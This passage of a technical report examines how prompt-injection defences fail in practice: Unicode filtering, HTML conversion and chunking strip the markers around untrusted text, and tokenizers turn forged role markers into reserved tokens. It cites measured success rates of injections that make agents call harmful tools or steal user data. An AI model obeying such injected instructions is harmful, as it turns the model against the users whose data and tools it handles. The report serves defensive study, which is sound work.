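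This is a strong argument for filtering, because deleting an injected instruction keeps it from reaching the model, whereas a marker only makes the model less likely to obey it. Filtering also makes the text the model reads match what a reviewer sees. But it does not remove instructions written in visible letters, so it cannot replace other defences. A developer can use both a filter and a marker by adding the marker after the filter has run.

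The filter itself is easy to get wrong. The Amazon Web Services post *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* examines a common Java filter that goes through the text once and deletes each tag character it finds. Java stores text in 16-bit units, and a character above U+FFFF, such as a tag character, needs two of them, called surrogates. If a complete tag character sits between the two surrogates of another, deleting it joins those surrogates into a new tag character. The filter has already passed that point, so the new character stays in the output.

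AWS therefore repeats the filter until a pass changes nothing. The process always ends because every pass that changes the text shortens it. Python does not combine stray halves in this way, so AWS uses a single pass there.

AWS also deletes the stray halves, because many models can recombine neighbouring halves. A filter that removes only complete tag characters needs to be repeated, but if it also removes the stray halves, nothing remains that could combine, and repeating it is only a safeguard.

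AWS's Java code also deletes 2,048 rare East Asian characters, from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF, a side effect that AWS does not mention in its post. The code finds stray surrogate halves by checking only the last 16 bits of each code point, and the last 16 bits of these characters fall in the same range. A person whose name includes one of them would lose part of the name. AWS does warn that the filter turns some flags, such as those of England, Scotland and Wales, into plain black ones.

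AWS suggests blocking as an alternative. Developers on its Bedrock platform can set a rule that rejects prompts containing tag characters and leaves other prompts unchanged. This avoids the problems of partial deletion but could also reject a harmless message with a Scottish flag emoji, so AWS advises developers to test the rule on their normal traffic.

### Provenance data in variation selectors

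The same kind of clean-up can delete useful marks unrelated to prompt injection. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told Unicode's technical committee about a scheme in the C2PA specification, a standard for recording where digital content came from. The scheme stores this record in plain text as a series of variation selectors. Unicode has 256 of them, so each can stand for one byte value. The designers chose these characters because they are invisible but valid, and the record can stay with the text when someone copies and pastes it.

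All four normalization forms would preserve such a record. NFKC_Casefold would delete it, as would converting the text to ASCII or stripping accents by Unicode category. A filter for format characters would keep it, because variation selectors belong to a different category. Whether the record survives therefore depends on choices that programmers made for unrelated reasons. Someone worried about hidden instructions also has reason to delete these characters, since a reader cannot see what they contain.

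Constable and Hadley think the European Union's AI Act may be one reason for the scheme. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable format, and they worry that regulators may expect this even in a plain text file. They think the scheme violates the Unicode standard, which allows variation selectors to change a character's appearance only in listed combinations. The committee had already discussed a proposal for two control characters to declare the use of AI. It generally agreed that such information belongs in a higher-level format and planned to publish an explanation of the problems with invisible metadata.

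Unicode has three annotation characters that separate a note from the text it explains. The Unicode Consortium strongly discourages using them in plain text unless the sender and receiver have agreed to it. If a filter deletes only these characters, the note runs into the main text and can reverse its meaning. The Consortium tells programs that receive plain text to either keep all the characters or delete the note along with them. A language-model system that has lost the delimiters around a web page can seldom delete the page as well, because the user asked about it.

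## What HTML stripping and retrieval preprocessing do to markers

A marker that survives Unicode clean-up can still disappear during ingestion, the steps that turn a fetched page into searchable passages. HTML converters delete whatever looks like a tag, cleaning routines collapse spaces and line breaks, and chunkers cut pages into pieces that may contain no marker. Adding markers after these steps avoids the problem, but developers may be tempted to add them early, while the program still has a record of where the page came from.

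### Converting HTML to text

Programs remove tags in two main ways. A parser follows the rules that browsers use to build a tree of elements, and another routine collects the text from that tree. A pattern-based remover finds a "<" and deletes everything up to the next ">". The small retrieval library ractogateway has an optional step that strips leftover tags this way.

Both methods erase delimiters written as tags. Suppose a developer encloses a page in `<untrusted>` and `</untrusted>`, which are not HTML tags. WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, a chapter of the HTML standard, requires a parser to treat an unknown tag as an ordinary element and keep its content. A routine that then collects the text returns the page without the delimiters.

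The two methods differ on markers that only resemble tags. In the HTML standard, "<" begins an opening tag only if a letter comes next. A parser treats "<" before a vertical bar as ordinary text, so it keeps role markers that begin with "<|". The pattern deletes them because it doesn't check what follows the bracket. The table applies both methods to the earlier sample sentence.

| Marked text | After a standard parser | After the pattern |
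|---|---|---|
| `<untrusted>In this manner</untrusted>` | `In this manner` | `In this manner` |
| `<42>In this manner</42>` | `<42>In this manner` | `In this manner` |
| `<< In this manner >>` | `<< In this manner >>` | `>` |
| `<<In this manner>>` | `<>` | `>` |

The second row extends one of WHATWG's examples. A tag name can't begin with a digit, so the parser keeps the opening marker as text, but it treats a slash followed by a digit as the start of a comment and drops the closing marker. This could affect developers who generate random tag names. Ten of the sixteen hexadecimal characters are digits, so with random hexadecimal names a parser would remove only the closing marker about 62% of the time and both markers the rest of the time.

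In the third row, the pattern deletes the document along with its delimiters, because the first ">" it finds belongs to the closing one. The last row differs only by two spaces, but the parser loses the document too, because it reads the second bracket and the word after it as a tag named "in" and the other words as the tag's attributes. A developer would probably notice an empty page. But if the page contains a ">" of its own, the pattern stops there, and the model receives a page without its opening delimiter and first few paragraphs.

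Converting HTML to text can also create a marker. Web pages use the code `&lt;` to display an angle bracket, and the parser converts that code to a bracket. An article about prompt formats could therefore contain no closing delimiter when a program checks its HTML source, but contain one after conversion.

Datamarking the page before conversion causes a different problem, because HTML tags contain spaces too. If carets replace them, `<div style="display:none">` becomes `<div^style="display:none">`, and the parser reads everything between the brackets as the name of an unknown tag. The element's text stays but loses the style that hid it, so a converter that normally skips hidden text would include it. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to visitors, so datamarking before conversion could deliver more injections to the model. Base64 avoids this problem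 because it contains no angle brackets, but the converter then can't remove anything, and the model receives all of the page's markup in encoded form.

The result may also depend on the software version. Many programs use the parser libxml2. According to its release notes (GNOME, *libxml2 2.14.0*, 2025), its HTML tokenizer, which separates tags from text, now conforms fully to HTML5. An upgrade could change what happens to an unusual marker even if the developer changes no code.

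HTML comments can also hold markers. *Document Retrieval-Aware Chunking (D-RAC)* (2026), a method for preparing business documents for search, puts a comment with the page number before each page's text so that people can trace a passage to its source. Comments suit this purpose because most software ignores them, but a later HTML converter would drop them for the same reason.

### Evidence from Office files

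Text extraction from Office files can also lose labels. A spreadsheet cell may hold both a formula and the result of its last calculation, and the file records which is which. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that extractors can return the stored result without indicating where it came from, even when Excel would display a different number. They identified 21 constructions of this kind in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and each of the 13 extraction tools they tested returned content from at least one. By default, 16 popular open-source language-model projects mostly rely on the same few families of extractors, so a label that one extractor drops may be missing from many products.

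Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, measured the effect of losing formatting while keeping the words. They collected Word documents whose writers had coloured some requirements red or highlighted them, and asked a model to list the requirements the writers had singled out. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones. On 76 documents, the score was 0.690 with a parser that recorded the formatting, 0.150 with the converter Docling and 0.075 with plain text. None of the conversions raised an error or reported missing content.

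A second test ran 68 documents through a complete pipeline. The wording of marked requirements survived at similar rates for all three parsers, between 61% and 67%, but F1 ranged from 0.084 to 0.503. The lost marks therefore explain most of the difference in F1.

Zhao and colleagues argue that this loss makes models confidently wrong. With Docling, the model wrongly listed 4.3% of the unmarked requirements, about four times as many as with the researchers' own parser. But with plain text it wrongly listed only 0.5%, fewer than with their parser, so some models or formats lead to omissions instead of guesses.

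Of the published measurements, this one comes closest to measuring the silent loss of a security marker, but it doesn't involve injections. Its questions were also about the marks themselves, so the loss was visible in the answers, whereas it would not be with an ordinary request.

### Cleaning steps and their defaults

After conversion, many pipelines clean the text. In Haystack, an open-source framework for search and language-model applications, the cleaning component removes extra whitespace and empty lines by default, according to deepset's current documentation, *DocumentCleaner*. It can also normalize Unicode, convert text to ASCII, and remove repeated headers and footers, but these options are off by default. Developers can supply their own strings or patterns to delete.

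In deepset's example, three line breaks become a single space. Carets and guillemets survive this, but a marker that relies on layout may not. A blank line between the document and the user's request disappears, and a row of backticks on its own line may end up in the middle of a sentence, where Markdown no longer treats it as the start or end of a code block. deepset advises developers to turn off both defaults for Markdown because they damage headings, tables and lists.

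According to deepset, the conversion to ASCII strips accents and deletes other non-ASCII characters without replacing them, so guillemets and U+E000 would be lost. Unstructured's *Cleaning*, documentation for another widely used ingestion library, gives an example in which a registered-trademark sign stands between "contains" and "non-ascii", and the output is "containsnon-ascii". If U+E000 had replaced every space on a page, deleting it would turn each line into one long word. This would at least be easy to notice, because a search for any word on the page would probably miss the page.

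The option to remove headers and footers detects text that repeats from page to page. If a developer puts the same delimiter around every page of a long document, the cleaner could delete the delimiters as headers and footers.

Haystack runs normalization before the developer's own deletion rules, which is the safe order for removing forged markers.

Unstructured leaves most cleaning to the developer, who has to call each function. It does some automatically, such as repairing badly encoded quotation marks when it reads HTML. The optional functions can collapse whitespace, delete non-ASCII characters, remove punctuation and convert text to lower case. Another replaces dashes with spaces, which turns "RISK-FACTORS" into "RISK FACTORS" and would erase a delimiter made of a row of hyphens.

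With default settings, neither library would remove carets, guillemets or U+E000 from ordinary text. The risk comes from developers' own cleaning code and from options they turn on for other reasons, such as making search results more consistent.

### How chunking separates text from its markers

Chunkers usually make neighbouring passages overlap slightly. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) lists some common settings. Google's RAG Engine uses chunks of 1,024 tokens with an overlap of 256 by default, and Microsoft recommends 512 tokens with 25% overlap for its Azure AI Search. LangChain, a popular framework for language-model applications, by default uses chunks of up to 4,000 characters with an overlap of 200.

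Suppose a developer puts « before a page of 10,000 characters and » after it. With LangChain's default sizes, and ignoring small shifts to avoid cutting words, the chunks cover these characters:

- Chunk 1: 1 to 4,000, including the opening «
- Chunk 2: 3,801 to 7,800, with no delimiter
- Chunk 3: 7,601 to the end, including the closing »

A user asks about something in the middle of the page, and the retrieval step keeps only the second of the three chunks. The system prompt still tells the model never to obey instructions between « and », but neither symbol appears around the retrieved text, so the rule, read literally, treats nothing in the prompt as untrusted. If chunk 2 contains an injection, the model receives it as unmarked text.

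LangChain's *Splitting recursively* explains that overlap between chunks reduces the information lost where a text is cut. The overlap doesn't carry the delimiters into every chunk, because it copies only the text next to each cut and the delimiters are at the ends of the page.

Retrieving more chunks can make the result more confusing. If the program retrieves only the first two, the opening marker is present but the closing one is missing, so the user's question appears to be part of the untrusted text. If the program orders chunks by score and the third scores higher than the first, the closing marker comes before the opening one.

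Smaller chunks leave more text unmarked. At about four characters per token, the same page has around 2,500 tokens. Microsoft's recommended settings would cut it into seven chunks, and five of them would contain neither delimiter.

Datamarked text survives splitting better, since every chunk still contains carets. LangChain's recommended splitter tries to cut first at blank lines, then at line breaks, then at spaces, and only then between any two characters. Once carets have replaced the spaces, it may cut a long paragraph in the middle of words. LangChain describes the same problem for Chinese, Japanese and Thai and suggests adding suitable characters to the list of places to cut. For datamarked text, a developer could add the caret to that list.

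Base64 encoding works badly for retrieval because a search engine can't match a question in English with base64 text. Even if the search returned the right chunk, it might not decode correctly. Base64 text is made of groups of four characters, and a cut at a random position has a one in four chance of falling between groups. LangChain's default sizes are multiples of four, so its chunks of one unbroken base64 string would stay aligned, but a chunker that counts tokens could cut in the middle of a group.

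A program could restore missing delimiters if it knew that a chunk came from the middle of an untrusted page. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026), a proposal for retrieval systems in the humanities, criticizes such systems for often returning fragments without their location or boundaries. LangChain can store each chunk's starting position alongside it, but this option is off by default. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls for research into retrieval systems that track where text came from until the prompt is complete. Storing each chunk's label separately from its text would also protect the label from the cleaning steps.

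### Text for the index and text for the model

Removing accents, capitalization and unusual symbols can help an index match searches, but the model needs the original text and its markers. If a pipeline keeps only one copy of each passage, whatever a developer does to the text to improve search also changes what the model reads. Haystack's example pipeline, for instance, cleans the text, splits it and stores only the result, so retrieval later returns the cleaned version.

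The Python library translit, which converts text between alphabets, has one routine for comparing text with a list of banned phrases and another for building an index. Its developers advise against using either on text that a model will read. The two routines are also not interchangeable. The index routine turns "Москва" into "Moskva", while the comparison routine produces a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters. Deleting all non-ASCII characters, a common shortcut, is worse because it reduces the greeting "Привет мир" to a single space.

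The advice is easy to miss. The documentation for translit also includes a sample function, "prepare_for_llm", that combines the two routines. According to a comment inside the function, its output is for indexing and matching, not for prompts, but a programmer who saw only the name would reasonably use the output in a prompt.

Keeping the original page isn't enough if the model never receives it. *ScienceCUA* (2026), which gives software manuals to agents that operate scientific programs, stores both the raw HTML and the normalized text for audit but indexes only the normalized text. If a system marked its raw pages and then followed this design, an auditor who opened the raw copy would see intact markers that the model had never received.

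### A benchmark of cleaning as a defence

The same cleaning steps can also remove attacks. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested this on 6,200 pages in the style of social media. The injections were in hidden elements, off-screen text, image descriptions, screen-reader labels (ARIA) or text with zero-width characters. The models came from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and all were much less capable than today's best models.

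In every condition, the prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text. The "vanilla" condition had no other defence. "Sanitized" used DOMPurify, a common HTML sanitizer, to remove hidden elements and risky attributes. "Normalized" applied NFKC and stripped control characters. A further defence, attribution gating, required the model to cite a retrieved passage in every sentence and regenerated any sentence that lacked a citation. "All defences" combined sanitization, normalization and attribution gating.

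Guo and Wei also tested their fixed injections, and then an adaptive set, on 2,350 real blogs, forums and documentation pages. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the first column averaged over the five hiding places.

| Condition | Synthetic pages | Real pages, fixed | Real pages, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 24.9 | 22.7 | 28.9 |
| Normalized | 21.3 | 19.1 | 22.2 |
| Sanitized | 13.1 | 12.0 | 15.8 |
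| All defences | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Each step worked mainly against one type of attack, which the averages don't show. Normalization cut the success rate of attacks with zero-width characters from 23.2% to 7.8% and barely affected the others. NFKC doesn't remove those characters, so the reduction came from the stripping that ran with it. Sanitization cut the success rate of attacks in hidden elements from 34.0% to 12.3% but left that of zero-width attacks at 23.0%. Neither step had much effect on attacks in screen-reader labels. The combined defences lowered their success rate from 9.6% to 5.1%, which suggests that the citation rule caused most of that drop. Commands in a page's visible text made up 49% of the attacks that still succeeded.

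Guo and Wei describe the adaptive set only as red-team prompts, and they leave attackers who know the system's full prompt to future work. The small rise from 4.3% to 5.4% therefore doesn't show how well the combined defences would work against someone who had studied them.

Cleaning added little time to a typical query, which took 1,005 milliseconds without defences. Sanitization added 31 milliseconds and normalization added 5. For the slowest 5% of queries, sanitization added 154 milliseconds. Guo and Wei give no separate figure for the citation rule, which takes time because it regenerates sentences, so it is unclear how much time the best combination adds. Sanitizing and normalizing together also reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

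These results measure how well cleaning removes an attacker's text. The test pages contained no delimiters or datamarks from the defender, so the results can't show whether cleaning would remove those too. DOMPurify normally removes tags that aren't on its allowlist and keeps the text inside them, so it would erase the `<untrusted>` delimiter described above. A pipeline could therefore score better on this benchmark after adding a cleaning step that also deletes its own markers.

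Other retrieval tests are unlikely to reveal the loss because, as *PIXELRAG* points out, most work in the field assumes clean text and leaves out the conversion from HTML.

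## How tokenizers turn role markers into reserved tokens or plain text

If a role marker survives cleaning and chunking, the tokenizer can encode the same characters as one reserved token or as several ordinary ones, and some models treat the two very differently. The main risk at this stage is forgery, because a web page can contain the text of a role marker, and many tokenizers turn that text into the reserved token.

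### Subword tokens

Most language models use subword tokens, which include common words, parts of words and single characters. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, starts with single bytes, repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text, and adds each merged pair to the vocabulary. The tokenizer later applies these merges, in the same order, to new text. If it had learned only the merges t + h, th + e and i + n, in that order, it would split "then" into "the" and "n", and "thin" into "th" and "in". The byte-level version has all 256 possible bytes in its vocabulary, so it can represent any text.

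NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives the example of "deny all unauthorized users", which one tokenizer converts to 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198 and 102. The middle four numbers stand for the four words, while 101 and 102 are reserved tokens that mark the beginning and end of the text. The model uses each number to look up a vector, a list of values set during training, and works only with those vectors.

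### Reserved tokens and chat templates

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls reserved tokens "special tokens" and lists ones that mark the start or end of a text and the start of a user's or assistant's message. Each usually has a spelling as well as a number, so that programmers can write it in a template.

Chat models only continue a single sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates* by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. A chat template takes a list of messages, each with a role (such as system, user or assistant) and content, and joins them into one sequence with role markers between them. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make a model perform drastically worse.

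In Hugging Face's library, the template produces one long string, and the tokenizer then encodes all of it. Before applying any merges, the tokenizer searches the string for the spellings of reserved tokens and replaces each with its number. The string has no record of which characters came from the template and which came from a web page, so if a page contains the exact spelling of a role marker, the tokenizer produces the same reserved token that opens a genuine message.

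Mistral's *Control Tokens*, a guide from the French AI company, describes a design that prevents users from inserting role markers. In Mistral's first tokenizer, the markers around a user's message were ordinary text, so a user could type them and break the template. From the second version on, the markers exist only as numbers that no typed text can produce. The program encodes each message separately and inserts these numbers between the results. Mistral contrasts this with the Hugging Face method, which turns the request into a string before converting it to numbers.

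Protection against user text becoming reserved tokens depends on the software as well as the model. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) reports that text in a user's message still produced the model's reserved tokens when the newer Ministral-3-8B was run with its standard tokenizer.

### Karpathy's warning

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, warned about tokenizers that create reserved tokens from ordinary text. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) quotes him as saying that this leads to "footguns at best and LLM security vulnerabilities at worst". The title refers to SQL injection, in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command. Karpathy wanted programmers to add reserved tokens only through separate code, and guessed that about half of existing code had related bugs.

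In Willison's example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the tokenizer normally turns the marker that opens the assistant's message into a single token, number 32001. With the split_special_tokens option on, it turns the same characters into six ordinary tokens. Hugging Face added the option in August 2023, and it is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*.

If the option is turned on for a finished prompt, the tokenizer splits the genuine role markers too. Karpathy therefore recommended using it only for the text and adding the real markers in code. He thought Hugging Face's chat-template function could also be used, and Willison expected the function to handle the problem but wanted confirmation. Two years later, Yang and colleagues tested 256 popular chat tokenizers. All of them turned a marker spelled out in a user's message into a reserved token,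 and in 99.6% of cases this still happened when the template function was used.

Other software has different defaults. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error when text contains the spelling of a reserved token, according to comments in a copy of its code kept by GeneNetwork. The PyTorch project's fine-tuning library overrides that default and encodes the spelling as ordinary text. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini found that when a user typed the end-of-text marker, GPT-4 behaved as if it wasn't there, which looks like what this report calls erasure. A developer who moves a prompt between these systems could get a different result from the same string.

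Sometimes the mistake causes a visible failure. OSV's *vLLM* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes one in a popular program for running open-weight models. Before version 0.20.0, the program could crash if a user typed the reserved markers for an image or video without supplying one, because it looked for the missing data. A forged role marker needs no accompanying data, so it causes no such error.

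### Measuring what a reserved token adds

A forged role marker might work because the model responds to its text or because the tokenizer encodes it as a reserved token. Zhan and colleagues separated these explanations by changing only the token IDs. In Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, the twelve-character marker that opens a message can reach the model as one reserved token or six ordinary tokens, and both decode to the same bytes.

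Zhan and colleagues used InjecAgent, a test in which a model reads a tool result containing an injected instruction. The instruction is to use a harmful tool in "direct harm" cases and to send the user's data elsewhere in "data stealing" cases. The injected text included forged role markers that presented it as a system message. They counted an attack as successful if the model's next reply called the attacker's tool. They ran 400 cases of each type on one model from each of four families: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B.

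Splitting the markers also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might itself affect the model. The researchers therefore added a control that keeps the reserved tokens but splits ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt is equally long. The identity gap, written Δ, is the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between two prompts with the same text and the same number of tokens:

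Δ = ASR(reserved tokens, extra tokens elsewhere) − ASR(markers split into ordinary tokens)

The table gives success rates in percent and gaps in percentage points. "Plain labels" means the same injection with roles written in ordinary words instead of template markers.

| Model and attack | Plain labels | Split | Reserved, equal length | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
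| Qwen3-8B, data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5, direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5, data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

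For Llama-3.1 on direct harm, a 97.8% success rate means about 391 of 400 attacks succeeded, and 39.7% means about 159 did. The success of roughly 232 attacks therefore depended on which token IDs the tokenizer assigned to the same text. (The published gap is 58.2 points rather than 58.1 because it comes from unrounded rates.) The extra tokens alone lowered the rate only from 98.2% to 97.8%.

The attack on Llama-3.1 did worse with split markers than with plain labels. Once the reserved token was gone, the text of the real marker therefore did not help the attacker on this model.

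The gap is 39 to 66 points on three of the four families, far too large to be noise. But even with settings that always choose the most likely token, repeating an identical run changed between 0.8% and 23.7% of the outcomes, because the serving software groups requests differently each time, which slightly changes the arithmetic. The researchers ran each comparison three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. The 8.1-point gap on Qwen3-8B met this standard, but the 0.5-point gap on data stealing did not.

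Their test used only cases where the two versions had different outcomes. If b cases succeed only with reserved tokens and c succeed only with ordinary ones, the gap over n cases is

Δ = (b − c)/n

Cases that succeed or fail both ways cancel out, so differences in difficulty between cases can't produce a gap.

The researchers also tested whether the gap arose because unusual tokens were most disruptive right beside the marker. They moved the control's extra tokens to just before or just after the marker, and the gap on Llama-3.1 stayed above 40 points. It also persisted with new samples of cases, with differently worded injections on Llama-3.1, and with other software running the model.

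The effect is smaller when an agent has to complete a whole attack, partly because fewer of these attacks succeed in the first place. On AgentDojo, a test of multi-step tasks, an attack counts as a success only if it achieves its goal after the tools have run. Across 409 pairs of user tasks and injected goals, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. In a separate set of banking tasks, splitting the markers cut the success rate on Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%.

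### Why Qwen3-8B differs

On Qwen3-8B, most of the attack's effect came from the text of the marker. The attack succeeded in 75.3% of direct-harm cases with split markers, compared with 20.4% with plain labels, so the model evidently recognized the forged message from the marker's characters.

Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, the success rate of attacks with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while attacks with reserved tokens became slightly more successful. The gap between the two grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Reasoning helped the attacker when the markers were split, apparently because the model used it to work out what the text was imitating. The same pattern was weaker in Qwen3-32B, where the gap was about 18 points with reasoning and 35 without it.

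The researchers think reserved tokens get their influence from training. During instruction tuning, which turns a basic text predictor into an assistant, these tokens appear only at real message boundaries. The vector for such a token can then come to signal that a new message with instructions has started. Ordinary tokens don't provide that signal, so the model has to infer the boundary from the text.

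Two further experiments support this account. The first compared three models before and after instruction tuning, measuring how strongly each favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. Making the marker a reserved token increased this preference in all three tuned models but in none of the untuned ones, apart from a negligible difference in one. The second experiment kept the token sequence the same and replaced only the vectors at the markers' positions. Using the average of the vectors for a marker's ordinary pieces reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1 from 98.2% to 58.4%. Using the vector of an unrelated reserved token reduced it only to 96.1%, so the influence lies in the vector, but the vector doesn't have to be the one for that particular marker.

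### Why an earlier study found no effect

In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared whole and split markers on Qwen3-8B. Splitting each marker into single characters lowered the probability of the tool call the attacker wanted only from 100.00% to 99.99%, but removing the markers' brackets lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the model responds to anything shaped like a tag, whether or not it is a reserved token.

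Zhan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the earlier study measured success. Deng and colleagues included only cases where their attack had worked and a plain injection had failed, and they measured a probability instead of counting successful attacks. When Zhan and colleagues selected cases the same way, the probability on Qwen3-8B was above 99% in every case, and splitting the markers into characters lowered it by only 0.14 points. But the same split lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B by 54 points. On Llama-3.1, where the starting probability was lower, the split reduced the probability from 95.5% to 55.7%.

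Zhan and colleagues started the tool call themselves and measured, at that single point, the probability of which tool the model would name. This leaves out the reasoning that comes before a call and any reply in which the model would have called no tool.

The replication may not be exact, because Deng and colleagues describe measuring the probability of the token that opens a tool call, not of the tool's name. Their result about brackets still holds, and it agrees with the later finding that Qwen3-8B relies mainly on the text of the markers. The mistake was to generalize from that model using a measure that could barely fall.

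### When the reserved token matters less

Yang and colleagues also compared reserved tokens with the same text encoded as ordinary tokens and found a much smaller effect in their first test. Five models did simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive, on text that contained an injected instruction to output a fixed string. The system prompt described the task but didn't warn about injections.

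On average, the attack succeeded 62.4% of the time with no markers, 92.8% with forged user-message markers in ordinary tokens, and 99.9% with the same markers as reserved tokens. Adding the markers in ordinary tokens therefore raised the success rate by 30.4 percentage points, while switching to reserved tokens raised it by only another 7.1. In ordinary tokens, misspelled markers worked as well as correctly spelled ones, at 93.0%.

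This is partly another ceiling effect, since an attack that already works 92.8% of the time can gain at most 7.2 percentage points. In a second test, the researchers added an instruction to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table gives the resulting success rates in percent.

| Model | No markers | Markers in ordinary tokens | Markers as reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
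| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 23.3 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |

On Llama-3.1 and Ministral, the warning to treat untrusted text as data stopped almost every injection without markers, but injections with forged reserved tokens still succeeded nearly every time. On GPT-OSS-20B, neither the warning nor the type of token made much difference. Keeping untrusted text from producing reserved tokens is therefore most useful when the model already obeys such a warning.

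Removing the reserved tokens can also backfire. When the injection imitated a system message instead of a user message, and the system prompt contained no warning, this raised the average attack success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%. Yang and colleagues point out that the injected words remain inside the user's real message after the tokens are removed.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the two studies found opposite effects from splitting the markers in a forged system message. The success rate fell from 98.2% to 39.7% in the study by Zhan and colleagues, but rose from 25.7% to 90.9% in the study by Yang and colleagues. The first study put the injection in a tool result and asked for a tool call, while the second put it in the user's message and asked for some text. The results probably differ because a model normally obeys the user's message and has less reason to obey a tool result. If so, the first study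 is the better guide for agents that read web pages through tools, and the second is the better guide for programs that paste documents into the user's message.

Yang and colleagues also tested forged tool results on the two models whose templates support them. Removing the reserved tokens lowered the average success rate from 33.1% to 7.4%. Nearly all of this drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, since the attack almost never worked on Ministral.

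### What the usual option leaves out

The Hugging Face option splits only tokens marked "special" in the tokenizer's configuration. Many models also have reserved tokens for the start and end of a tool call, a tool result or a passage of reasoning, but their configurations often list these as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. The tokenizer still converts the text of each token listed this way to a single number when the option is on.

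The label "special" also determines which tokens a program can skip when it turns a model's output back into text, according to Hugging Face. Agent software often finds tool calls by looking for their markers in that text, so skipping the markers would hide the calls. This may be why developers so often leave tool markers out of the special group, although it also means the option doesn't apply to them.

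Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that met their criteria. Many share a tokenizer, so there were 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, covering 255 of the 400 models, the option left intact at least one tool or reasoning marker that an outsider's text could produce. The median was four such markers and the maximum was 19. Qwen3 has six and DeepSeek-V3.1 has 13, while Llama-3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models have none.

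Yang and colleagues found a similar result in a separate audit. With the option on, 56.6% of their 256 tokenizers still allowed forging. The share was 84.7% for the Qwen family and zero for Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's tokenizers. The audit counted only markers that a model's own template uses, and most of the forgeable markers were for tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

To test whether this matters in practice, Zhan and colleagues built injections using only the markers that the option misses. These imitated a second tool result, a weaker attack than imitating a system message, but the identity gap was still 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models they tested. The option therefore gives the least protection in the part of the prompt where agents receive most of their untrusted text.

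### Two repairs that fail without an error

A developer who turns on the option and tests it with a start-of-message marker will find that it works, but will get no warning that the tokenizer still turns tool markers into reserved tokens. Zhan and colleagues list this as the first of two repairs that fail silently.

The second is to call the tokenizer's merging step directly, which skips the search for reserved tokens. This stops reserved tokens from appearing, but it also skips two earlier steps, the normalizer and the pre-tokenizer. The normalizer may apply a Unicode form such as NFC. The pre-tokenizer divides text into rough pieces and converts each byte into a stand-in character that the merging step recognizes. Without these steps, spaces at the start of a passage disappear, accents stored as separate characters are lost, and an emoji produces no tokens.

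For example, if "café" arrives with its accent as a separate character, the model would receive "cafe". A message made up entirely of emoji would reach the model empty. Reserved markers usually contain only unaccented letters and common symbols, so a developer who tested the repair on these markers would see correct results.

Another common approach is to delete the markers from untrusted text before tokenization. Yang and colleagues found that such filters blocked every variant they tried. But filters damage pages that legitimately discuss the markers, such as documentation or system logs. When the researchers asked models to copy, count or edit markers in short blocks of text, accuracy was 8.5% with standard tokenization, 2.2% after deletion, and 59.9% when the markers were encoded as ordinary tokens. Accuracy was low with standard tokenization because a model that tries to copy a marker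 may end its own message.

### Encoding trusted and untrusted text separately

The repair that Zhan and colleagues recommend uses two versions of the tokenizer. The normal version, E, encodes the trusted parts of the prompt. The second version, E′, is a copy without the search for reserved tokens but with the normalizer, the pre-tokenizer and the merges intact, and it encodes the untrusted text. If p is the trusted text before a web page u, and s is the trusted text after it, the model receives the token numbers

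E(p) + E′(u) + E(s)

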